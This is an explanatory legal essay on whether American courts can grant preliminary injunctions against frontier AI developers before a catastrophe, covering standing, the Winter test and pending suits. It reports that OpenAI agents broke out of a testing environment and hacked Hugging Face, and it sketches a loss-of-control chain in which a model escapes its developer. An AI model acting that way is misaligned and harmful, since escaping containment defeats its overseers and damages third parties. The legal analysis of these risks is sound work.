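# Preliminary Injunctions Against AI Developers Before a Catastrophe Happens

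## What a preliminary injunction is and what a court asks before granting one

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made before trial, that forbids a party from doing something, or less often compels the party to do something, until the court decides the case. American judges grant and refuse these orders in many kinds of disputes, including those over trademarks, strikes, elections and logging. A few plaintiffs now want them against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the next models may cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, damage on a national scale, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Suits asking judges to halt the development of such models were pending in California, Florida and elsewhere in the United States in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI,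 Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### How a lawsuit unfolds, and why a court may act early

A civil lawsuit in the United States moves slowly and in a fairly fixed order. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what the defendant has done or threatens to do, which law that conduct breaks, and what the plaintiff wants the court to order. The defendant may then ask the judge to dismiss the case because the law would give no remedy even if every allegation were true. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Whatever remains goes to trial, followed by a final judgment, which the loser can appeal.

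Years can pass between the first of these steps and the last. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, he asked a federal court to freeze the company's conversion into a more conventional for-profit business while the case went on. At a hearing in February 2025, lawyers said the case might not be ready for trial until late 2026 or 2027 (Nayak, 2025, *Elon Musk faces long court battle over feud with OpenAI CEO*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that she rarely issues injunctions in disputes that will take many months to resolve, and that she was not inclined to freeze OpenAI's plans for that long. Musk's suit was not about a feared disaster, but the same reluctance would arise in one that was. The long wait leads the plaintiff to seek an order now, because the thing he objects to may be finished by the time of judgment. It also makes a judge hesitate, because the order would restrict the defendant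 for a year or two before anyone has proved that the defendant did something wrong.

A court steps in before trial when waiting would make its eventual judgment worthless. Suppose a landowner plans to fell a stand of old oaks tomorrow, and a neighbour claims the oaks are hers. If the judge does nothing and the neighbour wins in two years, the oaks will already be gone.

### Three kinds of order

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs injunctions in federal court and provides for two orders before trial, the temporary restraining order and the preliminary injunction. The temporary restraining order is quicker and preserves the status quo until the parties can argue over a preliminary injunction. It lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it, and in a true emergency a judge may grant it without hearing from the other side, according to Florida Justice's guide to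 the rule.

A judge who hears only one side can easily go wrong, so the rule limits restraining orders issued without notice. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the court must then hold the preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of everything on its calendar except older matters of the same sort. The party that won the restraining order must pursue its motion at that hearing or lose the order, and the defendant can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice. States have similar rules. Minnesota's *Rule 65. Injunctions*, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, allows a judge to act without notice only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also tell the court in writing what she did to give notice, or why she should not have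 to.

A preliminary injunction lasts longer than a temporary restraining order, normally until final judgment. A federal court can issue one only after notice to the defendant and, usually, a hearing. Florida's courts call it a temporary injunction. To get either a restraining order or a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff usually has to post an injunction bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been a mistake.

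A court grants a permanent injunction as part of the final judgment, once the plaintiff has won, and the injunction has no built-in expiry date. By then the judge has the full record of the case. At the preliminary stage she has only what the parties could put together in a few weeks or months, and for a restraining order she may have only the plaintiff's sworn statements.

### Standing and the power to hear a case

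A federal judge has to settle something else before she can consider any of these orders, which is whether she may hear the plaintiff at all. Article III of the Constitution confines the federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to require that the plaintiff have a personal stake in the dispute, and it calls that requirement standing. Justice Antonin Scalia set out the three elements in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which Justia publishes:

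1. The plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, that affects the plaintiff personally, and that has either happened already or is imminent.
2. The injury must trace back to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent act of someone outside the case.
3. It must be likely, as opposed to merely speculative, that a ruling for the plaintiff would remedy the injury, a requirement that lawyers call redressability.

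Nothing on this list concerns whether the defendant broke the law, so whether a plaintiff has standing is a separate question from how strong their case is.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a dispute over federal officials' pressure on social media platforms, the Supreme Court (2024) repeated that plaintiffs must demonstrate standing for each claim, against each defendant, and for each form of relief they seek. A plaintiff who wanted a federal court to stop five AI companies from both building and selling new models would therefore have to show standing against each company, separately for the order on building and the order on selling.

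### The Winter test and the choice to act

A plaintiff with standing may ask for an order. Whether the court should grant it depends, in federal court, on a test with four parts, which takes its name from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), also on Justia, a challenge by conservation groups to the Navy's use of sonar in training. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the plaintiff must establish the following:

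1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, which means that at the end of the case the court will probably find that the defendant's conduct is unlawful.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment, usually for money, could not make good.
3. The balance of equities tips in the plaintiff's favour, so that refusing the order would do more injustice than granting it.
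4. The order would be in the public interest.

A federal court has no power to decide a case if the plaintiff lacks standing, however alarming the facts. If the plaintiff has standing, the judge applies the Winter test, which leaves the decision to the judge's discretion within limits. Roberts called the preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right", and a judge may refuse one even when the plaintiff has a good claim. On appeal, a higher court decides standing afresh, and must raise the issue itself if nobody else does, but it will overturn the trial judge's weighing of the hardships only for a mistake of law or fact or an abuse of discretion.

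*Winter* shows how far a court's discretion can go. The Court declined to decide whether the conservation groups would probably win on the law. It struck down the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged because, even if the groups had shown irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. It added that a similar permanent injunction would be wrong even if the groups won at trial. Their claim was that the Navy had failed to write an environmental impact statement, and a court could order the Navy to write one without interfering with its use of sonar. Similarly, a plaintiff who tries to stop an AI developer by proving a paperwork violation could win and get only an order to correct the paperwork.

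### Who has to prove what

The plaintiff carries the burden on every element of both tests. A developer can therefore defeat a motion for a preliminary injunction by showing that the plaintiff's evidence falls short on one element, without proving that its models are safe.

How much evidence the plaintiff needs depends on the stage of the case. Under *Lujan*, general allegations of injury are enough in the complaint, but once the defendant moves for summary judgment, the plaintiff must offer specific facts in affidavits or other evidence. A motion for a preliminary injunction falls between these stages. The plaintiff tends to file it in the first weeks of a case, after seeing few or none of the defendant's documents, but a complaint alone will not support it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the Court in *Murthy* required a "clear showing" that the plaintiffs were likely to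 establish each element of standing. Roberts had used the same phrase in *Winter* for the plaintiff's right to the injunction itself. The timing is particularly bad for a suit against an AI developer, since much of the best evidence about what an unreleased model can do is in the developer's own files.

### Federal courts and state courts

Article III binds only the federal courts. Each state decides through its own constitution, statutes and precedents who may sue in its courts, and some states allow suits that a federal court would have to dismiss. State courts also apply their own tests for injunctions. Many of these closely resemble the Winter test, but they don't have to match it.

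Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court for an order against OpenAI before trial. His June 2026 complaint bases the court's jurisdiction on a Florida statute and on common law (law that judges have built up through their decisions), so Article III does not apply. He also argues that when a Florida statute expressly authorises the state to seek an injunction, the state has to show only a substantial likelihood of success and need not separately prove irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). This is one party's reading of Florida law, and the judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November. If Uthmeier is right, the state would not have to meet one of the hardest parts of the federal test.

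Differences like these probably influence where plaintiffs file. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the coalition of nonprofits that sued five frontier developers on 12 November 2026 filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court.

### Stopping training and stopping deployment

An order against an AI developer could apply to two activities, training and deployment. Training creates a new and more capable model through a long computation, in which the developer uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Deployment means putting a model to use, mainly by offering it to customers.

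Plaintiffs have sought to restrict development, deployment, or both. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in federal court explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a temporary restraining order against deployment alone, and only in Hawaii, until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. Uthmeier's motion would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofits in San Francisco would leave today's products on the market and apply the freeze to future ones, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

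The choice matters because catastrophes could start in different places. Some would depend on public access to a model, as when a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, and a ban on deployment would close off that route. Others could begin inside the developer's own systems, during training or testing. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer was involved, so an order barring OpenAI from releasing new products would not have prevented it.

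In another, middle case, a developer finishes a model, keeps it from the public and uses it for its own research. The nonprofits argue that the danger could grow as developers rely on their models to build the next ones without human intervention, which CBS News calls recursive self-improvement. To address this, they want a second ban, on putting into operation programs designed to improve themselves autonomously, according to 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a Politico report. A court's order would have to specify whether a company "deploys" a model that runs only on its own computers, since federal Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail and without referring back to the complaint.

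A ban on training would cover more of the possible harms than a ban on release, but it is a much more drastic order to request from a judge. A ban on release would make the developer lose sales, while a ban on training would halt its research. The judge would also have to impose the training ban because of a model that does not exist yet and nobody has been able to test.

### Why the remedy has to come early

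In most lawsuits the plaintiff suffers the harm first, then sues and collects damages. Damages could not remedy human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect them. After a national disaster, the losses might exceed anything that a company or its insurers could pay. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits cite a securities filing in which Anthropic, one of the defendants, said that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite such a risk. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the nonprofits' complaint, therefore wants the court to act before there is "devastating and irreversible harm", according to the press release that Orlando Advocate published as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. But a plaintiff can prove least before the harm happens. There are no victims of the catastrophe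 to testify and no wreckage to examine, so the evidence is limited to forecasts, smaller incidents and the developers' own warnings. The Supreme Court has not made allowances for this. In *Winter* it said that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough, and it quoted with approval a treatise that rules out preliminary injunctions against "the possibility of some remote future injury".

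## How likely a future injury must be before a federal court will hear the case

A future injury can support standing only if it is imminent, which is probably the hardest part of the test for a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe. Federal judges require that the threatened injury be "certainly impending" or that there be a "substantial risk" it will happen. Neither phrase sets a numerical probability. The leading case on both concerns government wiretaps.

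### The surveillance case

Before 2008, officials who wanted to intercept a conversation for foreign intelligence had to persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that they had probable cause to think their target was a foreign power or its agent. They also had to identify the phone lines or other facilities they meant to tap. In 2008 Congress enacted section 702, which dropped both requirements when the target was a foreigner outside the United States. Officials could not use it to target Americans, but they might still collect an American's words when she spoke to a target.

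In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a group of American lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations lacked standing to challenge a 2008 surveillance law. They had sued on the day it was enacted. Some of them represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay or spoke regularly with detainees' relatives abroad. They said they had given up certain calls and emails and would have to travel to hold those conversations in person, but they had no proof that anyone had listened to them.

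Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, counted what had to happen before any plaintiff suffered an interception:

1. Officials would have to decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. They would have to use section 702 for the purpose, though they had other surveillance powers.
3. The judges of the surveillance court would have to approve the government's procedures.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
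5. The plaintiffs would have to be parties to the particular conversations that officials intercepted.

The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities" and held that the injury was not certainly impending. The first three links depended on what officials and judges would choose to do, and Alito said the Court was reluctant to accept theories that "require guesswork as to how independent decisionmakers will exercise their judgment". The plaintiffs also had no specific facts about whom the government was targeting. When someone suggested at oral argument that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was listening, Alito answered that the plaintiffs had to prove standing. He added that such a procedure would let a terrorist file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance. The plaintiffs' burden of proving standing applies in full to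 a suit against an AI developer, although the concern about terrorists has no real counterpart there.

As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that they were already injured because they were paying to avoid surveillance. Alito replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. On that reasoning, a person who builds a shelter because she fears AI could not sue over its cost. Alito also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to challenge the law. The same reasoning would defeat a claim that courts must hear suits before a catastrophe because nobody could sue afterward.

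In footnote 5 of the opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that its cases do not always require literal certainty and that it had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm. One of its examples was *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which growers of ordinary alfalfa feared contamination from a genetically engineered variety. They could show that farmers were planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-growing areas and that the bees that pollinate alfalfa fly at least two to ten miles. Alito left open whether "substantial risk" is a separate and easier standard, because he thought the surveillance plaintiffs failed under either one.

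Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions were very likely. The plaintiffs talked about terrorism with exactly the sort of people the government wanted to hear from, and officials had the motive and the technology to listen. Officials had also intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client. The surveillance court approved all but two of the government's 1,676 applications in 2011, and the government had withdrawn those two. Breyer also argued that the majority misread the phrase "certainly impending". In some older cases the U.S. Supreme Court had treated a certainly impending injury as enough for standing without saying it was necessary, and in others the phrase concerned when an injury would happen, not whether. He thought the Constitution required something closer to a "reasonable probability". He asked whether a court would turn away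 homeowners threatened with flooding by an unlawful dam because the risk was only 60 percent and not 90.

The two sides disagreed mostly over what counts as evidence that an injury is likely. Breyer was willing to infer what would happen from motive, capacity and past behaviour, while Alito wanted facts about these plaintiffs' own contacts. Breyer's method would help an AI plaintiff show that developers will build more capable models, since they plainly have the motive and capacity and have done so repeatedly. It would help her much less in showing that one of those models will kill people.

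A plaintiff suing an AI developer has one good argument for confining *Clapper* to its facts. Justice Alito wrote that the standing inquiry is "especially rigorous" when a court must decide whether another branch of government violated the Constitution, and a suit against a private company does not require that decision. So far this argument has not persuaded a judge. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied *Clapper* to a private developer and found harms that AI "could" or "may" cause too speculative for standing.

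### How the standard has fared since 2013

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court said that a plaintiff may show either that an injury is "certainly impending" or that there is a "substantial risk" of one. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise candidates without being prosecuted under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The group had already faced one complaint under that law, and the state's elections commission handled many such complaints every year. These facts made the threat of prosecution credible, even though prosecution was not certain.

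The most useful later case for an AI plaintiff may be *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Trump administration planned to ask about citizenship on the census, and several states argued that noncitizen households would then fail to respond, causing an undercount that would lose those states federal money. The government answered that this loss depended on other people breaking the law by not responding. The Court still found standing, because the states relied on the predictable effect of government action on other people's decisions, and trial evidence showed that noncitizen households had responded at lower rates in the past. A plaintiff can therefore have standing even when the injury depends on the illegal acts of independent people, if the plaintiff can show how those people are likely to behave. A terrorist who misuses a model is also an independent person acting illegally,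 but there is no statistical record, like the one for census responses, of who would use a chatbot to start a pandemic.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) treated damages and injunctions differently. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but it had never sent most of those reports to anyone. The Court held that people whose reports were never sent could not collect damages for a risk that never materialised. It added that a person exposed to a risk of future harm may seek an injunction to prevent it, at least if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. That second rule would apply to a plaintiff who seeks an injunction to prevent an AI catastrophe.

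In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), a case about the removal of social media posts, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk of injury "in the near future". The Court would not assume that the government would cause future removals, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the officials' pressure had largely subsided by the time of the suit. The "near future" requirement matters for AI because a forecast may spread the danger over decades. Earlier that month, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Court had required a "sufficient likelihood" of future injury, which is no more exact.

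Trial judges still count links. In April 2025 Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies, and the federal government went to court to stop it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *United States of America v. State of Hawaii* (2026), the judge dismissed the case because the claimed injury required four predictions:

1. what claims Hawaii would bring;
2. that Hawaii would win them;
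3. how the companies would react;
4. that their reaction would hurt federal interests.

Hawaii did file its suit the day after the federal government sued, but this did not help the federal government because a court judges standing on the facts as they were when the plaintiff filed the complaint. A plaintiff who sues an AI developer early may likewise have to file a new complaint, even if a later event shows that the fear was justified.

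### Courts that count odds

In other cases, courts start from a probability and decide whether it is large enough. The earliest that people usually cite is *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal law that capped the industry's liability for accidents, arguing that nobody would build the plants without the cap. The Court let them sue because of the effects of ordinary operation, mainly the warming of nearby lakes and small releases of radiation, rather than the risk of a meltdown. Breyer pointed out in *Clapper* that the exposure to radiation was certain, though its health effects were uncertain.

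That suggests a way round the imminence problem for a plaintiff with a modest but certain injury. A neighbour who objects to a new data centre's noise or emissions, for example, could get into court without predicting any disaster. But the judge would fit the remedy to that injury, and an order to make the cooling fans quieter would not stop a training run.

*Baur v. Veneman* (2003) is the most favorable decision for a plaintiff trying to prevent a catastrophe. Michael Baur, who ate beef, challenged a federal rule that let cattle too sick to stand be slaughtered for food. He feared the human form of mad cow disease, which is always fatal, though at the time nobody had found the disease in an American cow. A divided Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that he had standing at the pleading stage. The majority reasoned that the more severe the harm, the less likely it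 has to be, so a modest increase in the risk of a deadly disease can be enough. It also stressed that the government's own studies supported several of his main allegations. A plaintiff suing AI developers could similarly argue that the developers' published warnings support the claim.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many agency rules, has done the most to address numerical estimates of risk. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996) records that the court let timber and recreation interests challenge a Forest Service plan to leave more trees standing, because the plan raised the risk of forest fires. Ten years later, the court heard a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency had exempted some uses from an international ban, and an environmental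 group said the extra ultraviolet light would give some of its members cancer.

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) has become the standard example of a tiny risk that supports standing. The pesticide industry's expert put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the challenged rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. The council had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer. The same panel had earlier dismissed the case because it calculated the risk per year and found it trivial. It changed its mind when the agency's expert, who had built the model that both sides used, explained that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. The judges expressly declined to say whether courts should calculate the odds at all.

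A year later, in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the court was much less receptive to a claim of future injury. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted a stricter rule on dashboard warnings for underinflated tyres and said that the agency's weaker rule would lead to several hundred extra injuries a year. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court and wrote the *TransUnion* opinion, wrote for the D.C. Circuit in 2007 that nobody could say who the victims would be or when the crashes would happen. Each driver's risk was remote, and adding together the remote claims of 130,000 members did not make any of them less remote. He said he would have found no standing on Supreme Court precedent alone, but because of the forest fire and ozone cases he stated a two-part test. The agency's action must substantially increase the risk of harm, and the total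 risk, including that increase, must also be substantial.

Public Citizen then hired a statistician, who estimated that one feature of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 12,000 at the top of the range. This was far above the figure in the ozone case, and the risk was of death instead of nonfatal cancer. The D.C. Circuit still ruled against the group in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008). The statistician had included recalled tyres, which usually fail for other reasons. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would give an earlier warning but ignored the 39 percent in which the warning would come later.

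### Why the smaller risk passed

A 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer was enough for standing, but the interceptions in *Clapper* were not, even though four justices thought them very likely, so probability alone cannot explain the cases. The number of steps between the challenged action and the injury cannot explain them either, since *Clapper* had five and the skin cancer case had four. The D.C. Circuit still called the chain in the skin cancer case "fairly straightforward": the agency allows more production, more production means more emissions, emissions thin the ozone layer, and thinner ozone harms people's health.

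The better explanation is the kind of uncertainty involved. In the ozone case, most of the steps between the agency's action and the injury were chemistry and physics. The defendant's own expert had built a model of them, and the two sides' estimates differed by less than a factor of two. Nobody knew which members would get cancer, but those figures supported a fair inference that at least one would. In the surveillance case, the uncertainty was about what officials would decide, and the plaintiffs had no way to measure it. The tyre case falls in between, because Public Citizen had numbers but its opponents discredited them.

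The ozone ruling may be vulnerable under *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would suffer harm. The inference about two to four members looks a lot like that argument. Still, the D.C. Circuit applied the two-part test again after *Clapper*, in *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015), a poultry inspection case in which the plaintiffs failed the test.

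### From a training run to an injury

The table sets out one plausible route from training to injury, in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen.

| Link | What it depends on | Independent third party? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer trains a model more capable than today's | The developer's choice | No |
| 2. The model can give real help in making a pandemic pathogen | A technical fact that nobody knows beforehand | No |
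| 3. The developer's tests miss this, or its safeguards are weak, and it releases the model | The developer's choice and competence | No |
| 4. Someone who wants mass death gets access and defeats the safeguards | The attacker | Yes |
| 5. That person obtains materials and makes the pathogen | The attacker and the suppliers, who might refuse | Yes |
| 6. Police and health authorities fail to stop the outbreak | Governments | Yes |
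| 7. The disease reaches the plaintiff | Chance, and how other people behave | Partly |

A defendant would use this list in its argument, and links 4 to 6 are the kind that troubled Justice Alito. The plaintiff would have to prove how attackers, suppliers and governments are likely to behave, much as the states in the census case proved how third parties were likely to behave.

Suppose instead that the model causes the harm itself. The developer trains it, the model pursues an aim its makers did not intend, the developer fails to notice, and the model escapes the developer's computers and does damage on a national scale before anyone contains it. The only independent people in this sequence are those who might contain the model. A court could treat the model itself as an independent actor, but that seems unlikely, since the law treats software as something its maker built. The escape by OpenAI's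 agents in July 2026 makes the early steps easier to believe, but the step from a break-in at another company to a catastrophe rests on forecasts. A plaintiff who relies on loss of control therefore depends on the choices of fewer independent people but has much less evidence for the last steps.

Counting the links in a chain of events can make an injury seem more or less likely than it is. If each of seven links has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the whole chain has a chance of about 21 percent. If each of Alito's five links had a 95 percent chance, as Breyer might have said, the interception would still be 77 percent likely. A long list makes each step look doubtful, even if it isn't. A catastrophe could also come about by several routes, and a plaintiff who describes only one understates the total probability.

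### What a one percent chance would mean for one person

Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, a 1 percent chance that some AI event within ten years kills a tenth of the population. Expert estimates of such risks vary enormously, and this one is only an assumption. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in the event is:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

This risk is 200 times the 1 in 200,000 in the ozone case and about 12 times the highest figure Public Citizen offered. It is a risk of death, and it covers ten years instead of a lifetime. Based on the numbers alone, a court that heard the ozone plaintiffs' case should hear this one.

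A 1 percent estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe probably would not be enough. One reason is that nobody has a model of AI catastrophe comparable to the one behind the ozone figure, which came from the agency's own model of a physical process. The defendant's experts would attack every input to the estimate. The D.C. Circuit has rejected an estimate based on real crash data because the statistician made errors in handling the data.

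The AI risk also differs from the ozone risk because the deaths would come together or not at all. In an organisation with 130,000 members, a 1 in 1,000 risk to each gives 130 expected deaths, against two to four expected cancers in the ozone case. But the cancers would arise more or less independently, so some member would almost surely get one. On the assumed figures, there is a 99 percent chance that the AI event kills no members and a 1 percent chance that it kills about 13,000. A judge therefore could not infer that any member *will* die, whereas the court in the ozone case relied on the inference that some member would be harmed.

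The calculation also covers the whole risk from AI, but the plaintiff must show how much of that risk the defendant adds. Public Citizen lost one of its claims because it never estimated how much safer its members would be under an alternative it had proposed. An AI plaintiff would similarly have to estimate how far the 1 percent would fall if the defendant stopped. The choice of period also matters. A risk of 1 in 1,000 spread evenly over ten years is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the ozone panel first dismissed its case based on an annual figure.

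It is hard to call a 1 in 1,000 risk "substantial" when a person who faces it will escape harm 999 times out of 1,000. Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court's precedents compel "a very strict understanding" of which risks count as substantial. Judges who accept that view may think 1 in 1,000 too low, however bad the outcome.

### Proposals to change the rule

Some scholars disagree with the courts. F. Andrew Hessick argued in "Probabilistic Standing" (2012) that Article III sets no minimum probability of injury, and that a person who faces any real risk of harm has a stake in removing it. He thought judges who want to keep out trivial claims should use their own prudential rules instead of reading a threshold into the Constitution.

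In "Standing's Expected Value" (2013), Jonathan Remy Nash proposed that courts consider a harm's expected value, which is its probability multiplied by its magnitude. On his view, a loss with a positive expected value is an injury. Federal agencies value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess the benefits of regulation. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is an expected loss of over $10,000 for each person who faces it, and a plaintiff whom a company had cheated out of $10,000 would clearly have standing. This seems the best available argument for a catastrophe plaintiff, and the court in *Baur* came close to accepting it.

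The D.C. Circuit had already given three reasons against the simplest version of the idea, that increased risk is itself an injury. Risk is abstract until something happens. Everyone in the population bears the same risk, so it is not personal to the plaintiff. And if calling a possible future harm a risk made it a present injury, the requirement of imminence would disappear. Kavanaugh also worried about the number of lawsuits, because almost every regulation leaves somebody slightly less safe than some alternative would, so almost anyone could sue over almost anything. This last objection has less force when the defendant is a private developer, because the plaintiff still has to prove that the company broke a law that gives her a right to sue, which would prevent most of these suits.

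Winters (2013) weighs the case for and against quantifying risk in standing disputes, and lists objectivity and help for judges who lack technical expertise among the perceived benefits. But the tyre litigation shows how easily a precise figure can hide bad assumptions. Nash's formula makes this worse for extreme harms, because almost any guess about probability produces a high expected value if the death toll is large enough. A court that adopted the formula would still have to test the guess.

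An AI plaintiff may have a somewhat better chance in the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, where several of the leading developers are located. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit described a split among the appeals courts over whether any demonstrable increase in a serious health threat is enough for a court to hear a case, and it listed the Ninth and Second Circuits on the side more open to such claims. But that list predates *Clapper*, and federal judges in Hawaii, which is also in the Ninth Circuit, have applied *Clapper* against the plaintiff who sued OpenAI and against the federal government.

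## Whose injury it is, who causes it, and whether an order would prevent it

A federal judge who accepts that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to count will still ask whether the harm would be the plaintiff's own, whether the defendant would cause it, and whether an order would probably prevent it. *Hunt v. OpenAI* (2025), probably the fullest federal ruling in a suit of this kind, went against the plaintiff on almost every point.

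### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and Hawaii resident, sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state. He had spent two years working with state legislators on plans for an Office of AI Safety and for rules that would apply before any harm appeared, but he writes in Scientific American that these efforts died early. On 6 May 2025, representing himself, he sued OpenAI in federal court in Honolulu and asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The first safety measures he sought were ones he said OpenAI had endorsed, including devoting 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, as it had earlier promised.

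No judge ruled on that request. Two weeks later Hunt filed an amended complaint, which made the motions attached to the old one moot, and he did not refile them. The new complaint asked for both emergency orders, but federal rules require a separate motion, so he had no motion for urgent relief before the court throughout the summer.

OpenAI moved to dismiss in June, arguing that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt answered in July that Hawaii's courts had already developed the legal framework he needed (MLex, *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied*, 2025). In August OpenAI turned to the political question doctrine, which keeps judges from deciding matters that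 the Constitution leaves to the elected branches (MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025).

On 17 September 2025 Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of standing, without deciding the political question argument. Her finding under *Clapper* rested on the complaint's wording, such as its claim that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge. She also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete. Hunt had cited experts' warnings about extreme risks, but the injuries Otake quoted were to things like jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language, and did not include Hunt's own death. *Hunt* therefore leaves open whether a person may sue to stop an AI system from killing him along with everyone else.

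Otake also found that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii. Hunt had cited his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy, and argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court lets people with that sort of background sue. Otake replied that a plaintiff in federal court has to meet the stricter federal standard. She quoted *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit denied standing to a computer specialist who feared that the United States would launch nuclear missiles on a computer's warning, because his expertise did not give him a personal stake. Likewise, a researcher who resigns from an AI company to warn the public might make an excellent witness, but her expertise would not give her standing.

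Finally, Otake doubted that an order would help, because rival companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii whatever the court ordered OpenAI to do. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, even though those cars produce only part of the world's emissions. Otake distinguished the case because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the agency, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right. A plaintiff with such a right does not have to meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy.

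The judge gave him until 8 October to refile all but one claim, which relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine. That doctrine binds the state and not private companies. He refiled with a new request for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)). OpenAI repeated the arguments that had already succeeded, saying that possible future harms are not an injury and that keeping one company out of Hawaii would not cure them anyway (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025)). The trade reports end there, and it is unclear how the court ruled on the renewed motion.

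Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI LP*, a May 2024 decision from the federal court in Northern California. That suit was mainly about OpenAI's use of people's online data for training, but the complaint also discussed AI's risks to humanity at length. The judge, Vince Chhabria, acknowledged that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Defendants will probably quote that line for years, but it is weak precedent because Chhabria was criticizing policy arguments in a privacy suit and had not been asked to prevent a catastrophe.

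### A danger that everyone shares

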